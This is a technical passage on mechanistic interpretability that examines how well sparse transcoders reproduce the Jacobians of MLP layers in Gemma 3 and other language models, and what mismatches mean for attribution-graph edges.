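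Gemma 3 normalises each MLP's output, using a learned scale for each coordinate, before adding it to the residual stream. The Gemma Scope transcoders predict this normalised output. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that, at many layers, fewer than ten neurons or features align with these scales and would dominate the cosine. They therefore leave the scales out of the MLP's Jacobian and divide the transcoder's decoder directions by the scales.

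A toy calculation suggests how much this can matter. Suppose two 100-dimensional layers each pass every input coordinate to one output coordinate. Both send the first input coordinate to the first output coordinate, but they send each of the other 99 to different outputs. Their alignment is 0.01. Multiplying the first output coordinate by 50 in both layers raises the alignment to 0.96, although the layers still send the other 99 input coordinates to different outputs.

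Normalisation before the layer affects the source-level test. It usually divides the residual stream by its overall size, and attribution graphs hold that divisor constant. The full derivative also includes the change in the divisor, which cancels any part of s that points along the residual stream, because lengthening the whole stream doesn't change the normalised vector. Either convention is defensible, but using one for the MLP and the other for the transcoder would produce a mismatch unrelated to how the two layers work.

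### Larger changes

Jacobians describe only the effects of very small input changes, whereas Ameisen and colleagues test larger perturbations. At one token position, they add a feature's encoder direction, a random direction or the effect of an upstream feature. They freeze attention patterns in both the original model and the replacement model, and keep the error terms so that the two models agree before the perturbation. They let inactive features become active, then measure the cosine similarity and normalised squared error between the changes in the two models at later layers.

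They consider upstream features the most realistic choice, because a random direction may fall where the model is relatively inactive, and the replacement model is most sensitive to encoder directions.

We should also compare the outputs of the MLP and the transcoder before they are added to the residual stream. The stream carries the perturbation past the layer unaltered, so the changes measured after the layer share this part in both models. Suppose the perturbation has length 1, and the MLP and the transcoder each respond with a vector of length 0.5, perpendicular to the perturbation and to each other. The two responses have a cosine similarity of 0, but the changes in the residual stream just after the layer have a cosine similarity of 0.8.

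Steering experiments can mislead in a similar way. Ameisen and colleagues point out that, with attention frozen, steering one feature and measuring another that it feeds directly will almost always confirm the edge between them in the graph, because the experiment measures the same fixed weights used to compute the edge. In Example A, such an experiment would confirm that the shortcut feature reads c, but testing whether the MLP reads c requires measuring the MLP's own output.

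*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, an October 2026 preprint, evaluates transcoders in three settings, none of which needs artificial perturbation. In the single-layer setting, a transcoder replaces one MLP and the rest of the model is unchanged. In the clean-input setting, transcoders replace all the MLPs, but each reads the original model's residual stream. In the error-propagating setting, each reads a stream that includes the errors of earlier transcoders. Transcoders that replicated every MLP's computation exactly would give similar results in all three settings, so a large gap suggests that the transcoders compute something different. But similar results are little evidence of exact replication. If every transcoder reproduced its MLP's outputs perfectly through shortcuts like the one in Example A, there would be no errors to pass on, and the three settings would still agree.

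Because the Jacobian treats the set of active features as fixed, it doesn't show what switched a feature on or what is keeping others off. In a TopK transcoder, a feature can turn off because another feature's input grew. In a JumpReLU transcoder, a feature's activation jumps at its threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, moving the feature's input from 0.49 to 0.51 moves its activation from 0 to 0.51. The derivative is 0 below the threshold and 1 above it, so no average of derivatives from the two sides includes the jump. Training code often substitutes an artificial gradient near the threshold so that the model can learn, and Ameisen and colleagues note that theirs is nonzero even for inactive features. Anyone who measures a Jacobian by running automatic differentiation on such code should first check that it returns the true derivative.

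A transcoder's Jacobian can match the MLP's at one input while their outputs still differ at inputs further away. For example, if an MLP computes ReLU(x) and a transcoder computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 2), their outputs and derivatives agree at x = 1, but at x = 3 the MLP returns 3 and the transcoder returns 2.

Example A shows the opposite failure. The two Jacobians have a cosine similarity of 0, and extrapolating from the transcoder's Jacobian would predict that deleting c reduces all three outputs to 0, yet the deletion changes neither layer's output. The deletion test misses the dip halfway between c = 1 and c = 0 because it compares only the outputs at those two points, and the Jacobian describes only the behavior at c = 1.

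## How well do trained transcoders match the MLP's Jacobian?

Trained transcoders match the MLP's Jacobian poorly in the few models where anyone has measured the match. Most of the evidence comes from Shabalin and Piotrowski, who examined six Gemma Scope transcoders, a sparser and a denser one for each of Gemma 3 4B, 12B and 27B. At layer 22 of the 4B model, about two thirds of the way through, they report an average Jacobian alignment of about 0.3. Their preprint dates from October 2026, and no other group appears to have repeated the measurement.

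They compared the MLP's Jacobian with the full transcoder's on every token of 64 web-text sequences from the FineWeb dataset. They then split the transcoder's active features into those that closely match a single MLP neuron and the rest, and scored each group separately.

As a baseline, they also scored the MLP's own strongest neurons. If the transcoder had 47 active features on a token, they computed the MLP's Jacobian from only the 47 neurons with the largest activations. Each neuron contributes a rank-one matrix, just as a feature does, so the baseline can't respond to more input directions than the transcoder can.

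### Features that copy a neuron

A strongly active gated neuron's input direction is either the sum or the difference of its two input rows, depending on the sign of its activation, so Shabalin and Piotrowski treat the neuron as two units. This gives 20,480 units in an MLP of Gemma 3 4B. A neuron feature is a transcoder feature whose encoder and decoder directions both have a cosine similarity above a threshold with the input and output directions, respectively, of the same unit. The threshold is 0.6 in some analyses and 0.7 in others, including the Jacobian comparison.

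These similarities are too high to be chance, since a random direction in 2,560 dimensions would have a similarity of about 0.09 with its best match among 20,480 others. In most of the 13 open-source transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski examined, neuron features also form a visibly separate cluster, although the cluster's edge varies from 0.6 to 0.9 between transcoders.

Above the threshold, a neuron's activation is also a better predictor of whether the matching feature is active. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured this for features whose decoders closely matched a neuron, using a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The median score was 0.32 for the 15 features with an encoder similarity between 0.5 and 0.7, and 0.96 for the 35 features between 0.7 and 0.85. The groups are small, but the jump between them is large.

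Even so, a feature near the threshold matches its neuron only roughly. The cosine similarity between two rank-one matrices d eᵀ and d′ e′ᵀ is the cosine between d and d′ times the cosine between e and e′. If both cosines are 0.7, the feature's matrix has a cosine similarity of only 0.49 with the neuron's contribution to the Jacobian.

Neuron features make up a small part of the dictionary but fire more than ten times as often as other features, on average. With the sparser Gemma Scope transcoders and a threshold of 0.7, neuron features are 7% of features in the later half of Gemma 3 4B's layers and account for 53% of activations there. In the earlier half they are under 3% of features and 22% of activations, and in the first few layers they are almost absent. Larger models have more of them. Two thirds of the way through the 27B model, with a threshold of 0.6, they make up 37% of the dictionary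 and 83% of activations. The transcoders there are no wider than those for the smaller Gemma 3 models, while the MLP has more neurons to copy.

This pattern is common but not universal. Neuron features account for more than half of late-layer activations in seven of the 13 transcoders. In the Qwen 3 1.7B transcoder, their share falls from 26% in the earlier half of the layers to 14% in the later half.

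### Where the alignment comes from

At layer 22, the neuron features alone reach an alignment of about 0.3, the same as the full transcoder, while the other features alone reach about 0.05. Across the late layers of all six transcoders, the neuron features and the full transcoder have almost identical scores. The other features stay at around 0.1 across layers, except in the last few, where Shabalin and Piotrowski found a different pattern that they can't explain.

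The number of features in each group doesn't account for the gap, because about half of late-layer activations come from each. But the sizes of their Jacobians matter too. Suppose that on some token the two groups' Jacobians are perpendicular, and r is the norm of the other features' Jacobian divided by that of the neuron features'. With alignments of 0.3 and 0.05, the full transcoder's alignment is

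(0.3 + 0.05r) / √(1 + r²)

which is 0.25 at r = 1, 0.29 at r = 0.5 and 0.30 at r = 0.34. If the other features were as sensitive to the input as the neuron features, adding them would noticeably lower the score. It barely changes, so they are probably less sensitive as a group, as well as less well matched.

An alignment of 0.05 is still far above chance, since random encoder and decoder directions in 2,560 dimensions would typically have an alignment within 0.001 of zero. Some of the 0.05 could come from both layers favouring the same few prominent directions in the residual stream, so it is hard to tell how much real structure these features capture.

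The headline value of 0.3 seems to describe the denser Gemma Scope transcoder. An appendix to the preprint lists alignments at layer 22 alongside the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the squared output error divided by the variance of the MLP's output. It includes two TopK transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained themselves:

| Transcoder at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B | Active features per token | FVU | Jacobian alignment |
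|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, sparser | 47 | 0.156 | 0.202 |
| Gemma Scope, denser | 154 | 0.106 | 0.296 |
| TopK | 32 | 0.195 | 0.225 |
| TopK | 64 | 0.166 | 0.276 |

The Gemma Scope and TopK transcoders have different target outputs, so their FVUs are comparable only within each pair. In both pairs, the transcoder with more active features has lower error and higher alignment.

The values in the last two columns differ widely. The sparser Gemma Scope transcoder explains about 84% of the variance of the MLP's output, but its Jacobian, even with the best rescaling, accounts for only 4% of the squared norm of the MLP's Jacobian. For the denser transcoder, the values are 89% and 9%. Neither transcoder's Jacobian could have reached 100%, because the number of active features limits its rank.

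The MLP's own top neurons have the same rank limit but match the Jacobian better. In late layers, their alignment is 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders'. Where a transcoder reaches 0.3, this puts the neurons at 0.4 to 0.5, or 16% to 25% of the squared norm instead of 9%. The neurons have a built-in advantage, since they respond to exactly the same input directions as the MLP and their sensitivity varies from token to token in the same way. But they reproduce the output much less accurately than the transcoders, so ranking by output error reverses the order. On Gemma 3 4B, before any correction, their FVU is above 1, so always predicting the average output would give a smaller error. Shabalin and Piotrowski suspect that the normalisation after the MLP is the cause.

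These results cover three dense base models, mostly on English text, and only very small input changes. The split between neuron features and other features covers only JumpReLU transcoders and leaves out skip transcoders. McDougall and colleagues found that adding the linear skip term improves the trade-off between output error and sparsity, but its effect on alignment is unknown.

### Which features come back after retraining

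If the MLP determined what a transcoder learns, two training runs that differ only in their random seed should produce the same features. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, with 64 active features per token. They counted a feature as recurring if the other run contained one that matched it above 0.7 in both encoder and decoder. The narrowest and widest transcoders gave these results:

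| | 32k features | 1M features |
|---|---|---|
| Recurring features | 9,800 | 22,000 |
| Neuron features | 8,100 | 11,500 |
| Features that are both | 7,600 | 10,500 |
| Activations from recurring features | 29.6% | 13.7% |
| Activations from neuron features | 25.0% | 12.8% |
| Activations from features that are both | 23.3% | 10.5% |

At the narrow width, 94% of neuron features recur, compared with about 9% of other features. At the wide width, the figures are 91% and about 1%. Making the transcoder roughly 32 times wider little more than doubles the number of recurring features. Still, at a width of 1M, just over half of the recurring features match no neuron, so training reliably finds more than neuron features.

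The JumpReLU results show this much more clearly. At a width of about 262,000, JumpReLU training produced 67,000 recurring features and 13,000 neuron features, so at least 54,000 recurring features match no neuron. The TopK pipeline had about 8,000 such features at a similar width. The training code accounts for only part of the difference, since a TopK transcoder trained with the JumpReLU code had 28,000 recurring features and 14,000 neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain the large group of recurring features that match no neuron. The group matters because the Gemma Scope transcoders, on which they measured the Jacobians of neuron features and other features separately, are also JumpReLU transcoders.

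Recurrence is also an indirect test of faithfulness. The shortcut in Example A would probably recur across runs, because training for sparsity favors it, and it would still depend on the wrong input. Testing whether the recurring JumpReLU features are faithful would require computing their Jacobian alignment as a group. The Gemma Scope release would allow this, because McDougall and colleagues include extra random seeds for one combination of width and sparsity at four layers of each model, including layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B.

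### How much is left over from initialisation?

In Shabalin and Piotrowski's TopK transcoders, non-neuron features have a median similarity of 0.48 to their random starting directions, but the similarities are spread almost evenly over the whole range, and many are above 0.8. Neuron features fire more often and so receive more updates, but this doesn't fully explain how much further they move from their starting directions.

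An encoder direction that keeps part of its random start is partly sensitive to inputs that may not affect the MLP's output. To estimate how much this lowers alignment, suppose a feature has a cosine similarity of 0.48 with its starting direction. The component perpendicular to that direction then has a relative length of √(1 − 0.48²), or 0.88. If the starting direction contributes nothing to the match with the MLP, the feature's alignment is 0.88 times what it would be without the leftover part. At a similarity of 0.8, the factor is 0.6. The leftover part therefore weakens the match, but for a typical feature it can't reduce a good match to near zero.

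Starting directions are an even less likely explanation for JumpReLU transcoders, where most of the features still in use move well away from them. Shabalin and Piotrowski checked this in a single run with the same starting scale as the TopK runs, so smaller initial weights don't explain the difference. Unlike both, Gemma Scope starts each encoder as a copy of the decoder. But if its features moved as much as those in the JumpReLU run, the low alignment of its non-neuron features must come mainly from what they learned.

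### Copying a layer without a sparsity penalty

Sparsity isn't the only obstacle to matching the Jacobian. Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained a gated MLP, without a sparsity penalty, to imitate the MLP at layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B. It had the same form and number of neurons as the original, so it could have copied every neuron exactly.

After about 330 million tokens, the student's FVU was 0.023, but only 73% of the original neurons had a counterpart that matched above 0.7 in both directions, and 52% had one above 0.9. Neurons with larger average squared activations were more likely to have a match, as we would expect when the loss depends only on outputs. Many neurons had perfectly matched output directions but less accurate input directions. Halving the student's width cut the share of matched neurons to 28%, and halving it again cut it to 6%.

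The mismatch on the input side is consistent with the transcoder experiment in *Sparse Transformer*, where the layer's true neurons were already sparse. The experiment didn't measure Jacobian alignment, but its average similarities allow a rough estimate. The estimate assumes that the right features fire, that each matches its neuron at 0.56 on the input side and 0.71 on the output side, and that the neurons' contributions are equal in size and perpendicular. The alignment would then be about 0.56 × 0.71, or 0.40, even though the transcoder's output error was 1%. The real value could be higher if frequently active neurons are matched better than rarely active ones, but the estimate suggests that poor alignment isn't limited to Gemma or to gated MLPs.

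### Does alignment get worse in larger transcoders?

Lindsey and colleagues measured alignment earlier, on an 18-layer Anthropic model, while comparing transcoders with a different kind of replacement layer. The transcoders' alignment appeared to worsen with scale, although they describe the work as preliminary.

Shabalin and Piotrowski's counts suggest a possible reason. In their TopK transcoders, neuron features account for 25% of activations at a width of 32k but 13% at 1M. If neuron features supply nearly all of the alignment, as they do in Gemma Scope, widening a TopK transcoder should lower its score. In the JumpReLU transcoders, the share stays near 47% between widths of 256k and 1M, so their alignment should stay about the same. Comparing the alignment of both kinds at several widths would test this explanation.

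### Cross-layer transcoders

The one-layer comparison doesn't apply directly to cross-layer transcoders, because part of a layer's predicted output comes from features that read from the residual stream at earlier layers. A small change to the residual stream at the layer itself changes the MLP's output but doesn't affect what those earlier features contribute to the prediction.

Shabalin and Piotrowski instead tested whether the features that use this ability most resemble neurons. They took two open-source cross-layer transcoders, one for Gemma 2 2B and one for Llama 3.2 1B. For each feature, they computed the share of its decoder's squared length that goes to later layers. For example, a feature that writes equally strongly to its own layer and four later ones has a share of 0.8. They correlated this share with the cosine similarity between the feature's encoder direction and that of the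 closest neuron in the layer where the feature reads.

The correlation was negative in every layer Shabalin and Piotrowski report, from −0.59 to −0.93. Features that resemble no neuron generally had shares above 0.8, while late layers contained a distinct group of neuron-like features with shares of around 0.5. They take these results, together with their single-layer results, as preliminary evidence that cross-layer connections are unfaithful to the original model.

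The correlation could be just as strong if every feature were faithful. A neuron writes only to its own layer's output, so a feature that copies one has little need for decoders into later layers. A feature that faithfully summarised the work of several layers would need those decoders and would probably resemble no single neuron. To test whether features with later-layer decoders are faithful, an experimenter could perturb the residual stream where such a feature reads and check whether the original MLPs at the later layers respond as its decoders predict.

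## Does a low match mean that the transcoder is wrong?

A low Jacobian alignment doesn't prove that a transcoder is wrong. With few active features, a transcoder can't score 1 even if every feature is right, and some of the MLP's sensitivity may not matter to what the model does. Together, these two points explain only part of the measured gap.

### The rank ceiling

The singular value decomposition splits a matrix into rank-one pieces that each map one input direction to one output direction. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. The strengths of the pieces are the singular values, s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ …, and their squares sum to the squared Frobenius norm of the matrix.

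With k active features, a transcoder's Jacobian has rank at most k. By the Eckart–Young theorem, the closest matrix of rank k to the MLP's Jacobian consists of its k strongest pieces, and it misses the rest. If two Jacobians have alignment c, their relative squared difference after the best rescaling is 1 − c². That can't be smaller than the share of the squared norm that the best rank-k matrix misses, so

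c ≤ √[(s₁² + … + s_k²) / (s₁² + s₂² + …)]

The right-hand side is the rank ceiling. If all 2,560 singular values of a Gemma 3 4B MLP were equal, the ceiling would be √(47/2560), or 0.14, for the sparser Gemma Scope transcoder at layer 22, and 0.25 for the denser one with 154 active features. The measured alignments, 0.20 and 0.30, are higher than that. The MLP's sensitivity must therefore be concentrated in some directions. (The number of active features varies between tokens, but under a flat spectrum this variation could only lower the average ceiling.)

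The MLP's top neurons give a better idea of how concentrated the Jacobian is. Where the denser transcoder reaches 0.3, the same number of these neurons accounts for 16% to 25% of the Jacobian's squared norm. The leading 154 directions must account for at least that much, whereas they would account for 6% if the spectrum were flat.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also computed the ceiling layer by layer for all six Gemma Scope transcoders. They conclude that the top neurons already reach most of it, and that modelling the Jacobian perfectly within the rank limit would gain little more. So rank explains much of the gap between 0.3 and 1, but not why the transcoders score lower than the same number of neurons.

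Two other results suggest that the rank limit isn't constraining the transcoders. The TopK transcoder with 32 active features has a higher alignment than the Gemma Scope transcoder with 47, although its ceiling is lower. In the Gemma Scope transcoders, the neuron features alone match the full transcoder's score with about half of the active features.

Neurons align better than the transcoder's features partly because their input direction and sensitivity can change from token to token. To estimate how much this matters, suppose each feature's input direction is the fixed sum of a neuron's two input rows, and the rows are perpendicular and equally long. If one of the neuron's two factors is three times the other, the feature's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the neuron's. If the sensitivities of the active neurons are also spread evenly between 1 and 3, giving every feature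 the same sensitivity multiplies the alignment by another 0.96. A top-neuron alignment of 0.45 would then fall to about 0.39, provided the neurons' contributions are roughly perpendicular. This is still well above the transcoder's 0.3, so most of the shortfall probably comes from which directions the transcoder learned.

### Does superposition blur the Jacobian?

Olah argues that we may not want a perfect match even where rank allows one. Models seem to represent more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over several shared neurons, which is called superposition. If a feature is spread over ten neurons and only that feature is active, Olah's very naive expectation is that the Jacobian will have one large singular value for the feature and nine small ones for the other things those neurons help to represent. On this view, the small values are a side effect of superposition,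 and a transcoder needn't reproduce them.

A toy version shows how much the blur could cost. Suppose a feature reads e and writes d, both of length 1. Neuron i reads e + rᵢ and writes d + qᵢ, where rᵢ and qᵢ belong to other features, are perpendicular to e and d respectively, and also have length 1. If the ten rᵢ are spread evenly enough to cancel when added together, and the qᵢ are arranged in the same way, the Jacobian with all ten neurons active at slope one is

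10 d eᵀ + (the sum of the ten products qᵢ rᵢᵀ)

This Jacobian has one singular value of 10 and nine of 1.11, as in Olah's picture. A transcoder with the single feature d eᵀ would have an alignment of 0.95, so missing the nine smaller singular values lowers the alignment very little. A transcoder that copied one neuron instead would have an alignment of 0.53.

Stronger interference lowers both scores. If the rᵢ and qᵢ have length 3, all ten singular values equal 10, and the feature and the neuron both score 0.32. But then no singular value is larger than the rest, so we have no reason to call nine of them a side effect. If the feature is spread over more neurons, it can score low even when one singular value is larger than the rest. With a hundred neurons, and 99 singular values each a third as large as the main one, the faithful feature would score 0.29.

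Blur of this kind could therefore produce a score near 0.3 by lowering the rank ceiling. But the faithful feature is the strongest piece of the Jacobian in these examples, so a transcoder that finds it still reaches the ceiling. A copied neuron would outscore the faithful feature here only if the singular values assumed to be small were larger than the large one. The measured transcoders score lower than an equal number of neurons, which is hard to explain if they have found the true features and left out only the blur. The toy is much tidier than a real layer, with a single active feature and evenly arranged interference, so this is an argument about plausibility.

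To tell blur from mechanism, an experimenter could check whether a small singular direction becomes large on other tokens. If the direction is blur, it belongs to some other feature and should become large where that feature is active. A direction that stays small on every token would need another explanation. A second test would push the residual stream along the small directions, by about as much as earlier layers normally do, and check whether the model's predictions change. If they do, those directions matter whether they are blur or mechanism.

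Even true blur affects the MLP's output, because the third neuron responds when an attention head happens to write along r₃. A transcoder that omits this response is a simpler account of the layer, but it is wrong about that head's effect. Olah treats simplicity and faithfulness as separate goals, and in this case they conflict.

Shabalin and Piotrowski describe a case that looks like superposition in Gemma 3 4B. When the model translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons at layer 22 respond. One fires on "red" and "transparent", another on colours in general, and the third on words that sound like "red", such as "ted". None of them fires only on "red". But one of their earlier TopK transcoders had two features whose top examples contained only the token "red". Combining four neurons' output directions approximated the two features' decoder directions with cosine similarities of 0.85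 and 0.78, compared with 0.73 and 0.58 for the best single neuron.

These features are easier to interpret than the neurons, and a test for neuron features would miss them. But Shabalin and Piotrowski point out that if non-neuron features were usually like this, they should still contribute to the Jacobian as a group. Instead, the non-neuron features' alignment as a group is about 0.05 at the same layer. That number comes from the Gemma Scope transcoder, which had only neuron features for the three neurons in its pruned graph for the prompt.

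### Replacements with more rank

If rank is part of the problem, we can change the replacement layer. Lindsey and colleagues propose a sparse mixture of linear transforms, or MOLT:

f(x) = the sum over transforms t of φ(e_t·x − b_t) U_t V_t x

Here e_t and b_t determine whether transform t is active and how strongly, and φ is the activation function. Where a transcoder feature writes one fixed vector, a transform multiplies the whole input by the matrix U_t V_t, which has low rank to save parameters. Training penalises each transform's activation multiplied by the Frobenius norm of its matrix, much as some transcoders weight activations by decoder length.

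For an active transform, the product rule gives a contribution to the Jacobian of

φ U_t V_t + φ′ (U_t V_t x) e_tᵀ

which has at most the rank of U_t V_t. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues got their best results with N transforms of rank 512, 2N of rank 256, and so on down to 16N of rank 32. With one transform of each size active, the L0 is 5 but the Jacobian can have a rank of up to 992.

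In their preliminary comparison on an 18-layer model, transcoders' alignment worsened with scale, while MOLTs' alignment was more stable and, at the same L0, substantially higher. On the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smallest MOLTs also had a better trade-off between error and sparsity than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation, though Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that poor tuning may have worsened the largest transcoders' results.

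"Sparse mixtures of linear transforms" attributes the higher alignment of MOLTs to the transcoders' rank limit. That is probably part of the reason, but matching L0 gives MOLTs a large advantage, since one active transform can respond to hundreds of directions and one active transcoder feature to only one. Comparing each replacement's alignment with the highest alignment possible at its rank would show whether MOLTs also choose better directions. Rank can't explain why transcoders got worse with scale, because at a fixed L0 the highest possible alignment depends only on the MLP, not on the transcoder's width.

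The extra rank also makes the units harder to understand. The conditions that activate a transform are about as easy to interpret as those for transcoder features (one high-rank transform fires on text in Spanish), but Lindsey and colleagues struggled to interpret what a transform does to its input. Interpreting transforms was easier within attribution graphs, though many edges ran through transforms for words like "is". However, transforms might avoid a known weakness of transcoders, which split addition into lookup-table features for single sums such as 6 + 9. That description is accurate in a sense but misses the structure the sums share.

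### Can a dense path raise the score without explaining anything?

Skip transcoders deal with rank more simply. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, introduced the linear skip term partly because sparse features alone allow only a low-rank response. On Pythia 160M, a transcoder with 32 active features increased the language model's loss by 1.23% without the skip connection and by 0.73% with it. The skip connection also slightly raised the features' automated interpretability scores.

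But a linear skip connection could also raise Jacobian alignment on its own. Suppose the MLP's average Jacobian over all tokens accounts for a quarter of the Jacobian's squared norm, and the part that varies from token to token is perpendicular to that average. A skip connection equal to the average would then have an alignment of 0.5 on a typical token, even with no active features. It would be the same matrix for every prompt, so it couldn't explain why the layer treats one prompt differently from another.

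The linear path could still be right, because part of what an MLP does may be linear, and an attribution graph can trace effects through a fixed matrix, as Paulo and colleagues note. The drawback is that a dense matrix connects nearly every earlier feature to nearly every later one. Paulo and colleagues leave a closer analysis of the skip connection to future work and suggest comparing it with an affine approximation of the MLP. A simple safeguard for the alignment score would be to subtract W_skip from both Jacobians before taking the cosine. The score would then measure how well the sparse features account for the part of the MLP's Jacobian that the linear path doesn't.

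The objection is stronger for the Mixture of Decoders, which Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, developed at about the same time as MOLTs. It first computes a dense hidden layer z = φ(Eᵀx), as wide as the original MLP's. Then it applies a sparse mixture of linear "experts":

MxD(x) = the sum over experts n of aₙ Wₙᵀ z = (Cᵀa) ⊙ (Dᵀz)

where a is the sparse vector of expert strengths and Wₙ = D diag(cₙ). The experts share D and differ only in the vector cₙ, which rescales each output coordinate. This makes tens of thousands of experts affordable, and each has the same rank as D provided that cₙ contains no zeros. For GPT-2 small, the layer has 21,490 experts and 3,072 dense hidden units.

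In effect, this is an ordinary MLP with a sparse set of controls on its output. If one expert were always active at strength 1, its cₙ were all ones, and E and D were copied from the original MLP, the layer would have an L0 of 1 and an alignment of 1 but no explanatory value. Trained layers partly resemble this. Oldfield and colleagues found that one shared expert tends to learn a common base transformation, which they compare to a skip connection, although they could train the layers without it and get slightly worse performance.

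The Mixture of Decoders paper reports better language-model loss than both transcoders and skip transcoders at every sparsity level in models of up to 3 billion parameters, and takes accurate reconstruction as some evidence of faithfulness. But however well it matches the MLP's Jacobian, a Mixture of Decoders leaves most of the layer's input dependence inside dense units that are no easier to interpret than the original neurons. MOLT transforms at least act directly on the residual stream. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that low-rank transforms encourage narrower, more interpretable roles, but they haven't established this.

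### Which errors change the model's predictions?

The Jacobians might also match poorly in ways that don't affect behaviour. One measure of behaviour is KL divergence, which measures how far the replacement model's next-token probabilities are from the original model's and is zero when they agree exactly. FVU instead counts errors in every output direction, including those that later layers ignore.

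For example, suppose an MLP writes two independent coordinates. The first has variance 9, and later layers don't use it. The second has variance 1 and determines the model's next-token prediction. A replacement that reproduces only the first coordinate has an FVU of 0.1 but loses the information that determines the prediction, while one that reproduces only the second has an FVU of 0.9 but preserves the prediction.

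Shabalin and Piotrowski found a milder version of this in real models. They kept only each MLP's top neurons and passed the result through a trained linear map. With this correction, the neurons had lower KL divergence than transcoders but higher FVU, and the pattern held across the models they tested. Without it, neurons did worse on both measures, as Ameisen and colleagues had found earlier. Adding a skip connection from the layer's input lowered the neurons' FVU but not their KL divergence. (The main text describes this as closing part of the gap in FVU, while an appendix ranks the neurons with a skip connection ahead of the transcoders.)

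They conclude that some of what transcoders capture improves reconstruction but isn't relevant to the model's behaviour. That seems plausible, but the comparison favours the neurons, because the linear map was trained with a KL term and standard transcoders aren't. Giving the transcoders the same kind of map would make the comparison fairer. The skip result is specific to this setup, since the skip connection did help predictions in the experiments by Paulo and colleagues.

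Like FVU, Jacobian alignment weights every output direction equally, so a transcoder could score poorly because of mismatches in directions that no later layer uses. To check for this, an experimenter could take the gradient g of the model's loss with respect to the MLP's output and compare gᵀJ_TC with gᵀJ_MLP. If these matched well while the full Jacobians didn't, the low score would matter much less.

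The existing results give transcoders little support here, since in late layers the top neurons match the Jacobian better and, once corrected, also preserve predictions better. Among the four transcoders at layer 22, the one with the lowest alignment had by far the highest KL divergence, at 4.59. But the one with the highest alignment had a KL divergence of 1.23, compared with 0.77 for one with slightly lower alignment. Four cases are too few to establish a relationship. Even low KL divergence on ordinary text can't rule out wrong input dependence, since the shortcut in Example A would leave every prediction unchanged.

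### Word-pair detectors

Transcoders do capture some things that individual neurons don't. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security" and "prime factors", against text in which only one of the two words appeared in its place. For each pair, they picked the feature or neuron in the first six layers that best separated the two kinds of text, then checked whether the text that activated it most strongly contained the pair. In Gemma 3 4B, it did for 75.6% of the pairs when they used Gemma Scope features and for none when they used neurons.

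This advantage seems to be specific to narrow concepts. On 113 broader classification tasks, on topics such as sentiment and programming languages, single neurons did at least as well on average as single transcoder features in all eight models tested. The first-layer MLP also has the information needed to separate the word pairs, since its best eight neurons together did so almost as well as eight transcoder features, with an average AUC of 0.991 against 0.996, where 1 is perfect.

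So a word-pair feature could faithfully summarise several neurons acting together. It could also be a memorising feature like the one in Olah's toy transcoder, because common word pairs recur often in the input and using one feature for each pair is a sparse way to handle them. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the original model represents these features. An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by gradually weakening the attention output that carries the first word and comparing the MLP's response with the transcoder's.

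A result from Qwen 3 4B suggests caution in interpreting a low match. A standard TopK transcoder produced matching features for 2.6% of the pairs. A Matryoshka transcoder, which is also trained to predict the output using only the first part of its dictionary, did so for 21.7%. Both separated the pairs about equally well. Both transcoders replaced the same MLPs, so the difference must come from how the transcoders were trained.

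## What does the wrong input dependence do to a circuit?

When a transcoder depends on the wrong inputs, the attribution graph built from it has the wrong edges, so it attributes activations to the wrong causes. This can happen even when every node has the right activation and the edges add up correctly.

### What an edge measures

Take a source feature s with activation a_s and decoder direction d_s, and a target feature t in a later layer with encoder direction e_t. The source adds a_s d_s to the residual stream. If we hold the normalisation factor constant and absorb it into e_t, the target's input is the dot product of the stream with e_t, and the source's share of that input is

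A = a_s (d_s · e_t)

This share is the edge. A source with an activation of 2 and a dot product of 0.5 has an edge of 1. Attention heads may also carry the source's output to the target, often from an earlier token. To include them, Ameisen and colleagues put a matrix P between the two directions:

A = a_s d_sᵀ P e_t

P sums all the routes from s to t through attention heads and the residual stream. Each route is linear because the attention patterns are frozen. For a cross-layer transcoder, the edge is also a sum over the layers the source writes to.

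Ameisen and colleagues compute P by running a backward pass through the original model with the gradient blocked at every MLP output, so the MLPs' own sensitivities do not enter this formula. The edge depends on what the target feature reads, and two transcoders trained on the same MLP can therefore give different edges on the same prompt.

If we multiply each edge from a source s to a layer's active features by the target feature's decoder direction and add the results, we get the transcoder's Jacobian applied to s, J_TC s, where s now stands for the vector the source delivers to the layer. The MLP's own response to that vector is J_MLP s. The source-level comparison measures the difference, ΔJ s, which is the graph's error for this source.

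### The graphs for examples A and B

In Example A, the transcoder takes a shortcut through c. With all inputs on, the correct graph and the transcoder's graph are:

Correct: a₁ → output 1; a₂ → output 2; a₃ → output 3

Transcoder: c → shortcut feature → outputs 1, 2 and 3

Each arrow has a weight of 1. The transcoder's other three features are inactive, so they don't appear. A later feature that reads the sum of the three outputs receives 3 in both graphs, so adding up its incoming edges wouldn't reveal a problem.

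All the credit goes to the attention head that wrote c, and none to a₁, a₂ or a₃. Because heads aren't nodes in an attribution graph, the credit passes through the head to whatever it copied, perhaps a feature at an earlier token. The head's attention pattern must depend on the three inputs, because no linear function of them is 1 when all three are on and 0 otherwise. But the graph treats the pattern as fixed, so it omits that dependence too. The inputs that the MLP uses are therefore missing from this part of the graph.

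In Example B, the transcoder redoes a conjunction that attention has already computed:

Correct: g → output

Transcoder: a₁ and a₂ → conjunction feature → output

The transcoders Ameisen and colleagues use have no encoder bias, but they could still learn this feature. A JumpReLU feature with pre-activation ½a₁ + ½a₂ and a threshold of 0.75 fires only when both inputs are on. Its two incoming edges are then 0.5 each and add up to its activation of 1. The head that computed g is missing from the circuit, and the MLP layer appears to combine the two inputs.

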